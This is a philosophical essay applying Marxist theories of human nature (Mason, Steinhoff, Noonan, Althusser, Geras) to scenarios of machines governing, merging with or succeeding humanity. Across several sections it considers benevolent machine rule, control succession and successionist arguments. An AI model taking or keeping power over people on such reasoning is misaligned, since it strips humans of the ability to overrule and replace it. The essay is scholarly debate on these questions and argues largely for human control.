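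An autonomous machine would therefore refute Marx's sentence but leave much of his theory intact. People would have built something with their own labour, lost it and come under its rule, which is an unusually literal form of alienation from the product. Two parts of the theory would need to change. Marx expects work that torments the worker to satisfy someone else, but if the machine felt nothing, nobody would be satisfied. Abolishing private property would also no longer be enough, since workers who took the company from its shareholders would gain legal title to a machine that the shareholders did not control. At least some Marxists take the possibility seriously, and Cosmonaut's *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (2023) investigates whether an artificial "universal machine" would require a change to Marx's theory.

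### Paul Mason's defence of the human being

Erich Fromm and Raya Dunayevskaya did much to bring Marx's 1844 manuscripts to the postwar left. Dunayevskaya, a labour organiser in the United States, made an early English translation of them. Fromm combined Marx with psychoanalysis in what he called radical humanism, and wrote in a late book that under fascism a man is hardly distinguishable from a robot. The British journalist Paul Mason draws on both in *Clear Bright Future* (2019), according to *Paul Mason's Socialist Humanist Manifesto*, a review in the *International Marxist-Humanist*. His book is the fullest recent attempt to defend the human being on the basis of species-being.

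Mason expects autonomous machines to ask humans on what basis they demand control over them. He told the London student newspaper The Beaver, in *If Brexit's the worst thing that happens to Britain, I'll be relieved*, that nobody can answer without a theory of human nature. His theory is that evolution, by complete accident, made humans into engineers, imaginers, language users and cooperators. He thinks creatures with these abilities could probably free themselves from want over time and transform themselves as they did so. Mason calls this a teleology, meaning that human nature has a goal, though he stresses that humanity may not reach it. He says someone who accepts this theory can tell the machine that they "do demand the right to control" it.

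According to the *International Marxist-Humanist*, Mason's book lists the characteristics he considers unique to humans: constant learning, consciousness and reason, imagining before creating, life in ordered groups, and language. He acknowledges that chimpanzees and baboons also live in groups. The review excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *Radical Humanism and Anthromodernism for the 21st Century* credits him with drawing on both the young Marx and recent science, including the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how humans differ from other apes.

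The goal matters to Mason because he doesn't trust codes of AI ethics. He told The Beaver that utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, and Kantians, who look for universal rules, do not answer the question "what should a human being be like?" Aristotle did ask that question, and Mason wants a modern version of Aristotle's ethics that includes some utilitarian and Kantian parts. He wants engineers to build machines around the resulting picture of a good human life.

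Having a goal does not by itself give anyone the right to control someone else. An autonomous machine could claim to have a goal too. On the capacity reading, it might be a species-being with as good a claim as Mason's, and the two would then have to negotiate. Machines also now use language fluently and plan what they make, so a defence that relies on the list of unique characteristics grows weaker as the technology improves.

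The idea that humans could liberate themselves is easier to defend, because it doesn't require them to be unique. People who are still working out how to live have a reason to refuse a ruler, even one with projects of its own. That gives them a right not to be controlled by machines. Mason wanted humans to have a right to control machines, which is a stronger claim and needs a further argument, perhaps from self-defence.

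### Essence and animals

Critics have long complained that the concept of species-being flatters humans at the expense of animals. In *Humanism = Speciesism* (1988), the sociologist Ted Benton read the 1844 manuscripts with the concerns of environmentalists and the animal rights movement in mind. His essay later went into a book that, according to *Monthly Review*, became the standard reference on Marx and animals. According to Wilde in *Marx Myths and Legends*, Benton and the philosopher Jon Elster charge that Marx had no respect for animals and thought them inferior.

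The charge is understandable. Marx measures the worker's degradation by how far the worker has sunk to "animal functions". He also says flatly that an animal produces only out of immediate physical need, which is hard to reconcile with a bowerbird decorating its bower.

Wilde answers that Marx compared humans with other animals to find out what is distinctive about humans, and that such a comparison need not express contempt. He points to Marx's sympathy for Thomas Müntzer, a radical sixteenth-century preacher who protested that people had turned all living creatures into property. Foster and Clark (2018), in *Marx and Alienated Speciesism*, complain that the critics neglect the debates Marx was taking part in. Those debates may explain why he wrote what he did about animals, but they don't show that it was true.

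If humans ranked above animals because they had more conscious control over their lives, a machine with still more control would rank above humans, and Marx would have given successionists their best argument. A humanist can avoid this conclusion by using the differences between species to explain what harms each one, rather than to rank them. Pointless work under someone else's orders harms a person in a way it could not harm a bee, and this would remain true even if there were beings cleverer than humans.

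Other critics object that species-being is essentialist, since it gives humans a fixed inner nature and derives history from it. Louis Althusser rejected the 1844 text for this reason. The French communist philosopher Lucien Sève (1974), in *Man in Marxist Theory*, accepted part of the objection. He argued that in 1844 Marx treated social relations as the outward signs of an abstract human essence. A year later, in his sixth thesis on the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, Marx reversed the order and identified the human essence with the ensemble of social relations. Sève thought antihumanists drew the wrong conclusion from this change. He argued that because social relations are relations between people, a theory of them is still a theory of people and needs a historical concept of the human.

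The manuscripts already contain some of that history, since Marx says there that only music awakens a musical ear and that the five senses are the work of all previous history. In *Human/Animal*, Gourgouris accordingly reads Marx's human as a relation to nature that keeps altering itself. *Digital labour, species-becoming and the global worker* proposes a historical understanding of species-being that takes account of digital networks and biotechnology.

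The historical version is a good reply to the charge of essentialism, but it is a weaker argument against a machine successor. If what is human has always been changing, one can ask why it shouldn't keep changing until it is a machine. Sève's version suggests part of an answer. If people are made by their relations with one another, a machine does not become human by absorbing a record of those relations, just as nobody joins a family by reading its letters. But a machine that people lived and worked with as an equal would be harder to exclude.

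### Case A: the benevolent machine government

In case A, machines govern well and people live in comfort. The argument that this *satisfies* species-being is stronger than many Marxists might expect. Nobody has to work for a living, so alienation from one's activity largely disappears. Everybody can produce free from physical need, which is when Marx thought people truly produce. They can build boats or study beetles, and keep whatever they make. They no longer compete for jobs, so they may also treat one another better. A socialist who wanted only an end to forced labour would have little to object to.

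The socialist writer Iain M. Banks imagined something close to it in his Culture novels, where superintelligent machines called Minds look after a society without money or compulsory work. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) document that many technology leaders admire the books, including Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Boucher and McAvan argue that the novels, though presented as anarchist utopias, make it seem normal for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf, and so risk making power seem apolitical and bypassing democratic agency.

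People in case A lack democratic agency. They decide how to spend their own days, but not what their society produces, what it does to the planet or how far it spreads into space. Yet species-being includes taking the species itself as an object, in practice as well as in thought, and Marx insists that individual life and species-life "are not two distinct things". A person who controls a workshop at home but has no say in the common life therefore realizes species-being only in private, which is at most half of what Marx was describing.

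Marx's remarks about money support the same conclusion. He says that a forced rise in wages would be nothing but "better payment for the slave". This doesn't apply directly to case A, whose citizens, unlike slaves, do not have to work. But he also criticises the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon's demand for equal wages, arguing that it would turn society into an "abstract capitalist" that employs everyone. A government of machines that owned everything and paid all citizens the same generous allowance would be in a similar position, and its citizens, though equal to one another, would all depend on it.

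Marx's *Third Manuscript* also contrasts a cave dweller, who is at home in his cave, with a poor tenant, who can never feel at home in a rented basement because the landlord may evict him. The machines in case A govern well by definition, so people living under them would be like tenants who need not fear eviction but still have no say over the house.

People may not steer their societies even now, a difficulty Mason raises himself in an extract from his book. He asks readers to imagine a machine that could run the country better than the government and would take all the important decisions in their lives, and he hopes they would scorn the offer. Then he asks them to replace "machine" with "market". For three decades, he says, millions of people have let market forces shape their behaviour and overrule their democratic rights. If he is right, case A would take away a power that most people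 scarcely have, and a kind machine may well be better than an indifferent market. A Marxist humanist can admit all this and still refuse case A as a final destination, because people could change the market by acting together, whereas case A is control succession, which by definition means they could not take their power back.

The three readings object to case A to different degrees. On the membership reading there may be nothing wrong with it, since every human being counts and is well looked after. On the capacity reading, people keep their ability to direct their lives but cannot use it on anything large. That reading may also count the ruling machines as the alienated workers, and the humans as the alien power, if the machines have wills of their own and spend their existence administering the comfort of others. On the self-emancipation reading case A fails outright, because people receive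 a good life from someone else instead of creating it themselves.

A socialist society could still use machines in government, as long as people can overrule and replace them. If people voted to hand over power permanently, they would exercise their collective will only once, and their children would never be able to exercise it.

A harder case is a machine that takes over the economy, abolishes poverty and then returns control to the people. Marx's observations about the French workers suggest that people who had not fought for their freedom would lack the habits to use it. That seems too strong, since most citizens of today's democracies never overthrew anyone and learned self-government by practising it. A temporary machine government might therefore be acceptable on Marx's premises. The practical worry is that after a few decades without governing themselves, people would be in a poor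 position to make the machine return control.

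## Changing the human and replacing the human

The historical version of species-being implies that people have always remade themselves, so a Marxist may seem to have no reason to object when they remake themselves as machines. Transhumanists face a similar difficulty. Loskutov (2025), in *Transhumanism versus humanism*, finds a contradiction in their movement between the wish to improve human nature and the wish to overcome it. Only improvement leaves human nature in place, but enough improvements could eventually replace every part of it.

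Two papers in the 2021 special issue of New Proposals accept that Marx thought of humans as creatures who transform themselves, but disagree about what this implies for Marxists. Steinhoff (2021), in *The Oppression of Nature and the Latent Transhumanism of Marxism*, argues that Marxists treat nothing natural as fixed and are therefore transhumanists without knowing it. Noonan (2021), in *Marxist Transhumanism?*, replies that Marxism and transhumanism address different problems and cannot be combined.

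### Steinhoff: nature as an obstacle

Adam Smith traced the division of labour to a natural human propensity to trade. Marxists answer that particular societies produced this propensity. Steinhoff asks them to reason about the future in the same way. If earlier "facts of nature" turned out to be products of history, some of today's may turn out to be changeable too. He calls this the "temporal inversion" of historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way people produce their living shapes the rest of their society. His argument has four premises:

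1. Humans have no fixed essence, and they change themselves as they change their surroundings.
2. They suffer from nature as well as from society, because they have bodies that fall ill, age and die.
3. Nature and society are so entangled that nobody can establish in advance that a particular form of suffering is unavoidable.
4. Marxists oppose whatever obstructs humanity's production of itself, which is why they oppose capital and religion.

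He concludes that Marxists should criticise nature as ruthlessly as they criticise capital, and he credits the xenofeminists with already doing so.

The second premise has a Marxist history. In the 1920s Leon Trotsky expected people under communism to gain voluntary control of their breathing, circulation and digestion. He did not believe that people who had stopped crawling before God, kings and capital would submit to "the dark laws of heredity". Sebastiano Timpanaro, an Italian philologist and Marxist, wrote in the 1970s that nature oppresses man. Some Marxists held that people in a communist society would feel at one with the collective and no longer experience death as an evil. Timpanaro replied that if a change of attitude were an acceptable answer to death, it would also be an acceptable answer to class society. But he thought that, outside science fiction, people would always be biologically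 frail.

Steinhoff takes the third premise from Timpanaro's critic Kate Soper, who argued that people never encounter nature in a pure form. She wrote that even death "comes in a thousand different ways". Steinhoff reasons that, if so, Timpanaro was not justified in calling ageing and death permanent based on the technology of his day.

Soper's point, however, is about how people die and doesn't show that they could avoid dying. Steinhoff can conclude from it only that nobody has proved death necessary, which is a good reason for research and not much more. The fourth premise is the weakest. Capital consists of what people do to one another, so they can end it by acting differently. Nature does not rule anybody, and its "oppression" is a metaphor. Anyone who wants to abolish a natural limit still has to explain why that limit is bad.

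Steinhoff has no standard for deciding whether a given change would develop human powers or end them. He adopts Marx's picture of human powers developing without any "predetermined yardstick", and he expects posthumans to suffer in ways nobody can yet imagine.

Even so, he does not argue for machine successors. He denies that transhumanists in general seek perfection, and he notes that the more cautious among them want to explore posthuman life in small steps. He leaves it to "collective humanity" to decide what is desirable in nature, which implies, though he doesn't say so, that humanity must still exist to decide. If people died out and left machines behind, they would no longer be producing themselves, so they would not have removed an obstacle to their own self-production.

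### Noonan: needs as a bond between people

Noonan admits that if transhumanists freed people from the limits of organic life, they would also end the exploitation and oppression that Marxists fight, since beings without needs cannot be exploited. But he thinks this would be no more a victory for socialism than for capitalism, because no human society would be left to organise, and theories of justice are for creatures who have to share scarce things.

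He also values the needs that Marx described in 1844, because he thinks they tie people together. If a friend is ill, I have to put my own plans aside and help. Nobody would make such claims on a superintelligence that could bring about whatever it imagined, so it would lose the social bond along with the inconvenience.

Noonan has two further reasons for keeping the movements apart. The first is that he expects a godlike superintelligence to take centuries at least, if it ever comes, whereas people engage in politics to change the near future. A movement that put the distant goal first would regard class struggle as a distraction from technological growth. The second is that such a mind would probably not care about human goods. At best it would ignore its human ancestors, and at worst it would get rid of them, much as technologically stronger societies destroyed weaker ones under colonialism.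 Noonan concedes that his points about society and time still allow someone to want socialism now and transcendence later, so he relies on the machine's indifference to rule out that compromise.

The argument from time is less convincing now than when it was made. Some employees of AI companies already expect a handover. A machine that ran an economy better than people do might be enough for one, even if it could not think objects into existence. If a handover could happen soon, it belongs among the political struggles that Noonan thinks socialists should be concerned with.

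The argument from indifference is a prediction about a separate machine, and engineers might prove it wrong. It also applies poorly to people who become machines, since they would at least begin with human concerns.

Noonan's definition causes more trouble because he counts only the complete escape from finitude as transhumanism. He says that anyone who wants less is better described as an old-fashioned humanist. This makes it almost true by definition that a Marxist cannot be a transhumanist, and it excludes many people who use the name. Steinhoff's earlier article, *Transhumanism and Marxism* (2014), cites a 2007 survey of members of the World Transhumanist Association in which 47 per cent placed themselves on the left. Such people often want fair access to medical enhancements more than they want to escape finitude completely.

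Noonan and Steinhoff are closer on medicine than they sound. Noonan welcomes vaccines and longer lives, and sets no maximum age. He believes people will eventually feel they have lived long enough and will make room for the next generation. Unlike Steinhoff, he thinks socialists must reject any technology that would permanently cut people off from the organic needs that connect them, even if everyone wants it.

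Noonan bases this limit partly on what people owe one another and partly on "an aesthetic preference for organic life over the machinic". The preference gives people who don't share it no reason to accept the limit. The obligation is a better basis, but it depends on need, whether or not the being in need is organic. An artificial being that got lonely, broke down and relied on others for repairs would have the kind of needs he values.

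### The second body

In *Remolding the Human*, Maidansky and Biryukov (2021) take a position closer to Steinhoff's. They take Marx's remark that nature is humanity's inorganic body to mean that people have two bodies, one they are born with and one they make out of the world by their labour. Habits, languages and laws exist in the second. In their view the human essence is entirely social, and they compare the organic body to a violin that social relations play. Someone who accepts this view has little reason to protect the organic body for its own sake.

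Maidansky and Biryukov would still put off immortality, because the division of labour turns people into narrow specialists and they see no merit in preserving such stunted personalities for ever. They prefer the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's hope that education could form all-round human beings. In 1963 a follower of Vygotsky opened a boarding school in Zagorsk for about 50 deaf-blind children. The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, who took part, was convinced that good teaching could lead such children to full mental development. If he was right, the experiment supports changing people's circumstances more than changing their bodies, since the teachers did not restore anyone's sight or hearing.

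Davydov (2020), in *The Transhumanist "Death" of Marxism?*, agrees with Steinhoff about what follows from Marx's premises but, like Noonan, dislikes the conclusion. If the essence of humans is to transform nature and themselves, he asks, who has the right to forbid them to build AI or redesign their brains? Yet a single powerful AI could make most people's creative work pointless, because nobody would want the results, and communism would become a society of superfluous people. Davydov thinks only a world state could control these technologies and guarantee equal access to them, so Marxists would have to give up their hope that the state will wither away.

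His worry about creative work is partly convincing. People still play chess and sing in choirs although machines or professionals do these things better, so lack of demand does not make an activity pointless. But Marx also valued the pleasure of making something that another person needs, and that pleasure would be harder to find.

### Giving abilities away

Alexander Sidorkin, a scholar of education, welcomed much the same prospect in 2024, calling it "liberatory alienation". People have always built their abilities into tools and then lost the abilities themselves. Hardly anyone can now make a Roman soldier's sandals or cross the Pacific by traditional Polynesian methods. Sidorkin argues that such losses can devastate people whose skills become worthless, but that they free society from drudgery, and that AI extends the process to routine mental work. He compares it to shedding a skin,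 which leaves a smaller human core of creativity, agency and the capacity for joy. People partly create this core by giving up their other abilities.

Sidorkin says people need not hand their creativity over to machines and can enjoy art made by both. He doesn't claim that machines could never be creative. He also accepts that AI will liberate people only if they win the political struggle over who controls it. Marx likewise made alienation depend on whether people keep control of what they build. Sidorkin's complaint that Marx tied the human essence to productive labour is only partly fair, since Marx thought people truly produce when no need compels them.

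Sidorkin's thesis risks becoming impossible to refute, because whenever a machine acquires an ability, a defender can say that the ability was never part of the human core. The thesis needs conditions under which it would be false, and at least four are available.

The thesis would fail if the abilities people wanted to keep decayed along with the ones they gave away. Sidorkin separates the mechanics of writing, which machines can take over, from original thought. If people who stop writing also think less well, they have lost more than the mechanics. Researchers could investigate this now by comparing students who delegate their writing with students who don't.

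It would also fail if automation took away people's wages without giving them security or free time, since they would then be unemployed and poor rather than liberated from work.

A third kind of failure concerns agency. Sidorkin assumes people can choose which abilities to delegate, but a company that leaves decisions to its managers may lose to one that leaves them to machines, and an army may face the same pressure. If everyone had to hand decisions to machines to keep up, the result would be control succession, even if people still enjoyed their music.

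The thesis would fail if no people were left. Humanity can acquire a new definition only while somebody fits it, so experiential succession could not count as liberation in Sidorkin's sense.

### Case B: five tests

In Case B, people freely merge with machines or make them their heirs. Assessing this case requires a test of when changing the human becomes replacing it, and none of these writers gives a general one. This section applies five possible tests, drawn from their concerns and from older arguments about personal identity, to three routes. In gradual merger, devices take over the functions of the body and brain a little at a time. In uploading, a computer runs a copy of someone's mind. Machine heirs are separate beings whom people build or bring up instead of having human children.

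Continuity of persons requires that the people who begin the change still exist at the end of it. Gradual merger can meet this requirement, since a woman with a cochlear implant is plainly the same woman, and it is hard to say which later device would make her someone else. Uploading may not meet it. If the scan left the original person alive, the upload would be a copy, and destroying the original would not seem to move her into the machine. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that leaving behind a replica with one's memories and character would be about as good as ordinary survival, so someone who agreed with him might not mind if uploading failed the requirement. Machine heirs do not meet it, because the people they succeed do not become them.

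Human children also fail the test of individual continuity. Humanity survives the death of every individual because new people join a society that already exists, learn from it and argue with it. A Marxist who thinks social relations make people human could look for continuity of society instead. Machine heirs who grew up among people might have that continuity, while uploaded minds who cut themselves off from everybody else might not.

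Consent requires that each person agrees, understands what is being offered and has a decent alternative. Case B stipulates free choice, so all three routes might pass, except that people who wrongly believe they will wake up inside the computer don't understand what uploading offers. Children born into a merged society never agreed to it, but no child agrees to be born an ordinary human either. People can also consent to being replaced. If a couple choose a machine heir, their family line ends even though they may have wronged nobody.

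Steinhoff asks for a collective decision, which case B does not guarantee. Billions of private choices could end the unaltered species without anyone having voted for that. The last unaltered people might find that no doctor knew how to treat them and no school would take their children. A society merging gradually with machines could debate each step and change course. Uploading would make voting difficult, since someone with a thousand copies might claim a thousand votes. People could decide together to create machine heirs, but once those people were dead, only the heirs could reconsider. A majority may settle what technology a society develops, but that does not give it the right to alter a dissenter's brain or force anyone to have children.

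A change is reversible if people can stop or undo it. Surgeons can remove an early implant, but not one that holds half of someone's memories. Uploading is irreversible for anyone whose body the scan destroys. A society that turns to machine heirs can change its mind only while enough people are able and willing to have children. But people cannot undo the invention of farming either, since billions now depend on it. Requiring every change to be reversible would have ruled out most historical changes. It is more reasonable to ask for greater agreement and better evidence for changes that are harder to undo.

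People are free from competitive pressure only if those who refuse can still live well. Gradual merger is the most exposed to the pressure that turns case B into case C, because it could build up one small enhancement at a time without anyone intending the final result. In *Transhumanism As the Evolution of the Real Subsumption of Labour Under Capital*, Ross (2021) interprets transhumanist hopes as a further stage in capital's control of the worker. Uploads might be even harder to compete with, since an employer could copy a good one instead of hiring. The pressure to choose machine heirs would be less direct and would come from the cost of raising a human child who might never earn a living. Socialists could remove much of this pressure by guaranteeing everyone an income, but rival states might still push their populations towards enhancement.

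Continuity, of persons or of society, is the only test of whether people have changed or been replaced. The other tests concern whether they had a fair say. A forced merger with machines could be a crime even if every person survived it. People who freely chose machine heirs could still be replaced by them, though the choice might wrong no one.

A Marxist who follows Steinhoff can therefore accept case B when it happens through gradual merger, provided that people decide on it together and those who refuse don't suffer for it. Noonan would object once the merged people stopped needing one another, and probably well before that, given his stated preference for organic life. Machine heirs are harder to justify on Steinhoff's premises, which allow people to alter themselves without limit. A machine heir is a separate being, so he would need a further argument to show that raising one in place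 of a child continues humanity's production of itself.

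## Theoretical antihumanism: explaining history without a human essence

Steinhoff and Noonan disagree about how far people may change themselves, but both argue from an idea of what human beings are. Louis Althusser thought Marx had stopped arguing this way in 1845. In his view, Marx founded a science of history when he stopped using a human essence to explain it, and Marxists who revived that explanation were abandoning the science. Althusser was writing about the Soviet Union and the French Communist Party, so the consequences for machine successors have to be inferred from his premises.

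### Why Althusser attacked socialist humanism

In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev condemned Stalin's "personality cult". According to Viewpoint Magazine's *Underground Currents*, communist parties then eagerly took up the young Marx's humanism, which in France also gave them common ground with Catholics and social democrats. The Soviet authorities declared that hostile classes had disappeared from their country and that the state now belonged to everyone. Althusser writes that the meaning of Soviet humanism then changed from the liberation of one class to respect for each person.

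Althusser did not object to the humanists' call for respect, and he wrote openly of the "terror, repression and dogmatism" in the Soviet past. But he complained that humanists could condemn these things without being able to explain them. The phrase "cult of personality" describes how a leader behaved, but doesn't explain how one man's psychology came to have such effects on a whole country. Althusser wanted Marxists to explain this by studying how the state was organised and which ideas supported it. He therefore called socialism a scientific concept and humanism an ideological one, meaning that "humanism" refers to something real but gives no knowledge of it.

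He supported this with an account of Marx's own development, in which the young Marx passed through two kinds of humanism.

As a journalist in the early 1840s, Marx held that the human essence is freedom and reason. He saw even feudalism as a form of freedom, though only as the privilege of a few, and he thought the modern state ought to make freedom everybody's right. Political action meant using a free press to remind the state of this duty.

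The Prussian state ignored the reminders. Young radicals had expected the heir to the throne to keep his liberal promises, but he became a despot once he was king. Marx turned to the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, who taught that people lose their own essence by attributing it to God and must take it back. Marx extended this idea to the state and to money. The 1844 manuscripts belong to this second stage, in which he described history as people losing their essence and recovering it through revolution.

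Althusser considers both theories rigorous, but both base their explanations on the human essence, and Marx broke with that approach in 1845. Marx began to explain societies using new concepts, such as the forces of production (roughly, labour, tools and know-how) and the relations of production (who controls these, and who has to work for whom). He denied that any philosophical humanism could explain history. He also classified humanism as an ideology, so his new theory had to explain humanism too.

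The main evidence is the sixth thesis on Feuerbach, in which Marx turned from the abstract individual to social relations. Althusser finds two postulates under attack there:

1. There is a universal human essence.
2. Each single individual has this essence and is its real subject.

Althusser thinks the two postulates depend on each other. A universal essence needs individuals to exist in, and individuals count as human only if each of them carries the whole essence, at least in principle. Economists accept both postulates when they start with a person who has definite needs and abilities and explain markets by what such a person would do. Someone using Marx's new method would explain why a weaver sells her labour by looking at who owns the looms.

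Unlike Sève, Althusser does not think the thesis supplies a new human essence. In a note of January 1965, he argues that Marx's phrase "the ensemble of the social relations", taken literally as a definition, "means nothing at all". He compares the phrase to a notice-board that directs people towards society. Those who follow it and study social relations find they no longer need the concept of man.

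Sève, among others, held that social relations are relations between people. Althusser later objected that they also involve things, such as land and factories, and that people's class depends on who has these things. This is true, but Sève's argument only requires that social relations involve people, which they can do while also involving things.

### An ideology people cannot do without

Althusser did not expect humanism to disappear once Marxists had recognised it as ideology. He defines ideology as a system of images, ideas and myths through which people live their relation to the world. The sun still looks close to people who know how far away it is, and money still looks like a thing to people who know it is a social relation. Even a communist society would need an ideology, he argues, because its members would have to keep adapting to new conditions and would need some picture of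 themselves to do so. In his introduction to *For Marx*, he repeats that he was in no sense condemning ideology as a social reality.

Marxists may therefore support a humanist movement, criticise it or try to change it, depending on what it does in a given situation. By the same reasoning, an Althusserian today could join a campaign to keep human beings in charge of AI, as long as she denied that its slogans explain why companies build the machines.

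Her position would be a little uncomfortable, since she would be campaigning in the name of an idea she regards as unscientific. Althusser warns that people who try to use an ideology purely as a tool are themselves caught by it. His example is the eighteenth-century bourgeoisie, who had to believe in universal freedom before they could persuade anyone else of it.

### A process without a subject

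Althusser came to describe history as a "process without a subject". In his account, people organise strikes, start firms and lose wars, but history is not the story of a single agent called Man who loses himself at the beginning and finds himself at the end. In a 1967 text that Viewpoint Magazine quotes, Althusser insists that Marx removed the notion of man from theory but left actual men in history.

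The British communist John Lewis defended the view that man makes history. Althusser replied that the masses make it and that class struggle is its motor (Generation Online, *Bookmarks on Althusser's 'Reply to John Lewis'*). Andy Blunden (2007) objects that classes then look very much like subjects, since they have interests and powers of their own. An Althusserian can answer that classes form only through struggle. Landlords and tenants, for example, become classes through their conflict over land, so neither class can have originated that conflict.

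The theory treats individuals as "bearers" of social relations (*Träger* in Marx's German). Suppose a manager closes a factory because labour is cheaper abroad. If she refused, the shareholders would appoint somebody else who would close it. Her position explains the closure better than her character does. *The theatre of economic categories* argues that the most decisive misunderstanding of Marx in the later twentieth century concerns the word "bearer". Many readers thought Althusser was reducing people to their functions. He answered that capitalism reduces them, and that a theorist who ignores this reduction will not understand exploitation.

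This kind of explanation suits case C, in which firms replace people without anyone deciding that people should be replaced. An Althusserian would look for the cause in ownership and competition rather than in human greed or the machines' ambitions.

### Foucault's face in the sand

In *The Order of Things* (1966), Michel Foucault, a historian of systems of thought whom Althusser had taught, wrote that man is "an invention of recent date". In a famous image, he wagered that if the present arrangements of knowledge were to crumble, man would vanish "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea".

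When Foucault called man a recent invention that might disappear, he meant a figure in European thought. He could not have meant the human species, which is hundreds of thousands of years old, so he was not predicting extinction, though the claim can sound that way alongside news about AI. He argued that from about 1800, scholars of life, labour and language treated man both as an object to investigate and as the being whose mind makes investigation possible. Earlier scholars had organised knowledge differently, and later ones might organise it differently again.

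In a March 1986 lecture published much later, the philosopher Gilles Deleuze (2018) joked about two ways of reading Nietzsche's version of the theme. On the comic-book reading, a new kind of being, a Superman, replaces existing humans. On the university reading, only the concept of man disappears. Foucault's remarks favour the second. In 1969 he told an audience that he wanted to find out how the concept of man had been formed and how it worked. He ended with the phrase "let us hold back our tears", which Deleuze took up in another lecture.

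In Foucault's sense, then, man could disappear while people carried on living. New machines might even cause this, if they led scholars to study language or thought without putting a human speaker or thinker at the centre. That would radically change academic research but would not, on its own, hurt anyone. The philosopher Étienne Balibar, one of Althusser's collaborators, thinks the analyses that support Foucault's line about man's disappearance are now more interesting than the line itself.

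### From explanation to value

A successionist might try to use these writers' work to argue that, because no human essence explains history, there is nothing special about human beings, and so nothing important is lost if machines replace them.

The argument moves from a claim about explanation to one about value. A doctor can explain a cholera outbreak entirely by bacteria and water pipes, without mentioning the patients' dignity, and still sit up all night with them. Althusser's alarming claim that we can know nothing about men until the philosophical myth of man "is reduced to ashes" is about how to acquire knowledge. In the same essay, he describes the aim of revolutionary struggle as "the end of exploitation and hence the liberation of man".

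To make the argument work, a successionist would have to add that people matter only because they carry an essence that unfolds through history. Althusser gives no sign of believing this. The idea is more tempting to humanists, who base their moral criticism of capitalism on that essence. If they stopped believing in the essence but still thought people's worth depended on it, they might well conclude that people don't matter. Althusser avoids this conclusion by rejecting both the essence and the idea that people's worth depends on it.

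Althusser offers little to replace it, however. He says that ethics is "in its essence ideology", so his science of history cannot show that exploitation is wrong, or that human extinction would be. An Althusserian who opposes machine succession has to find reasons outside that science. So does a successionist, because in Althusser's terms a claim to speak for the universe is no more scientific than a claim to speak for Man.

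Factual claims can still matter to moral arguments that rely on them, and some arguments against machine successors rely on the claim that humans have an essence. Theoretical antihumanists cannot object that successors would betray that essence, or cut short a history in which humanity was about to realize it. They must also reject Paul Mason's belief that human nature has a goal, and the complaint that people in case A have lost touch with their species-being. They cannot call the gradual merger in case B wrong merely because it leaves the human essence behind.

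An Althusserian can still ask about the relations people live in, and those in case A fulfill neither of two hopes Althusser held. He described the coming phase of socialism, in which the state would stop directing each person's destiny and people would face the "difficult task" of making their own lives. He also thought that, thanks to Marx's science, human practice could at last master the events of history. One can accept his theory without sharing either hope.

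Antihumanism undermines the successionists' position at least as much as their opponents'. In his 1967 text, Althusser credits Hegel with the idea of a process that has no subject except its own progress towards a goal, and argues that the mature Marx kept the process and removed the goal. Feuerbach had merely given the process a new subject, Man. Successionists who describe history as the ascent of intelligence, or consciousness as a flame passed from one torch to the next, replace Man with another subject and keep the goal. Anyone persuaded by Althusser should reject the idea that humanity existed in order to build its replacement. On this view, Case D would be a new history with its own causes, and would neither fulfil nor betray ours.

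### Could a machine be a bearer of social relations?

If individuals matter to the theory only as occupants of positions, a machine might occupy one, since the idea of a position doesn't require a human body. According to an account of structuralism on the website Ethical Politics, Althusser took the idea from passages in *Capital* where Marx describes economic relations as "personified and endowed with a consciousness and a will". Marx was referring to the capitalist, who in that role wants whatever capital needs in order to grow. An AI system that invests a fund's money and sells whatever falls short of a target already does part of the capitalist's job.

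But Althusser does not treat every working part of an economy as a bearer. In his account, the relations of production assign people to classes by assigning the means of production to some of them. A machine starts out as one of those means of production, owned by somebody. To become a bearer, it would have to hold a position in these relations itself, by owning property, making contracts or selling its labour (whether machines could be wage workers is a question for the theory of capitalism).

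Law is less of an obstacle than it seems. Companies are not human, yet they own property and sue one another. They act through people, but a state could allow a company to act through software alone. The software would then bear the legal relation of ownership as fully as any shareholder does.

Althusser's concept of ideology is harder to apply to machines. He argues that societies need ideology to shape people for their roles, and in a 1970 essay he describes how it addresses individuals as subjects, who then accept their place as if they had chosen it. Engineers also shape a machine for its role when they train it. Whether the machine then has an ideology depends on whether it lives its relation to the world, as Althusser puts it, or only produces the right behaviour. If it has no experience, it could hold an owner's position without believing in anything, unlike any ruling class so far.

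On the most natural reading, then, a machine could be a bearer of economic and legal relations, and perhaps of ideological ones. This conclusion is about how a society might function, and doesn't imply that the machine has moral standing or a claim to its position. A Marxist humanist can say that a human being in the same position is more than a bearer. Althusser could agree, since he denied only that whatever else the human being is explains how the position works.

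### Geras: what stays the same in people

*Reading Capital* provoked attacks "from practically every corner of the Marxist theoretical universe", according to The Charnel-House's *Althusser's reading of Marx in the eyes of three contemporaries* (2016). The French Communist Party's Central Committee met at Argenteuil in 1966 and declared that "there is a Marxist humanism". Two later critics in Britain made the objections most relevant to machine succession.

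In *Althusser's Marxism* (1972), the political theorist Norman Geras presented Althusser's project as an attempt to read Marx both critically and rigorously. In *Marx and Human Nature* (1983), however, Geras set out to refute what he called the legend that Marx had rejected the idea of human nature. He pointed out that the sixth thesis is ambiguous. Marx may have meant that social relations shape what people are like, or that they reveal it, and neither reading implies that people have no lasting nature. Only a third reading, that there is no human nature apart from social relations, supports the legend. Geras also cited a note in *Capital* where Marx distinguishes human nature in general from the form it takes in each epoch.

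Geras has a modest conception of human nature, in which people everywhere need food, shelter, rest and company, and can reason and make things. He thought Marx needed this conception because historical materialism begins with the fact that people have to produce what they need to live.

Althusserians can accept that people share these needs and still deny that the needs explain history. They can argue that hunger cannot explain why feudalism gave way to capitalism, because serfs and factory workers both get hungry. But a constant need can help explain an event when something else changes. Once landlords had fenced off the commons, the need for food drove many people to work for wages. Geras has the stronger argument, because human nature is part of many good explanations of history, even though it does not explain history by itself.

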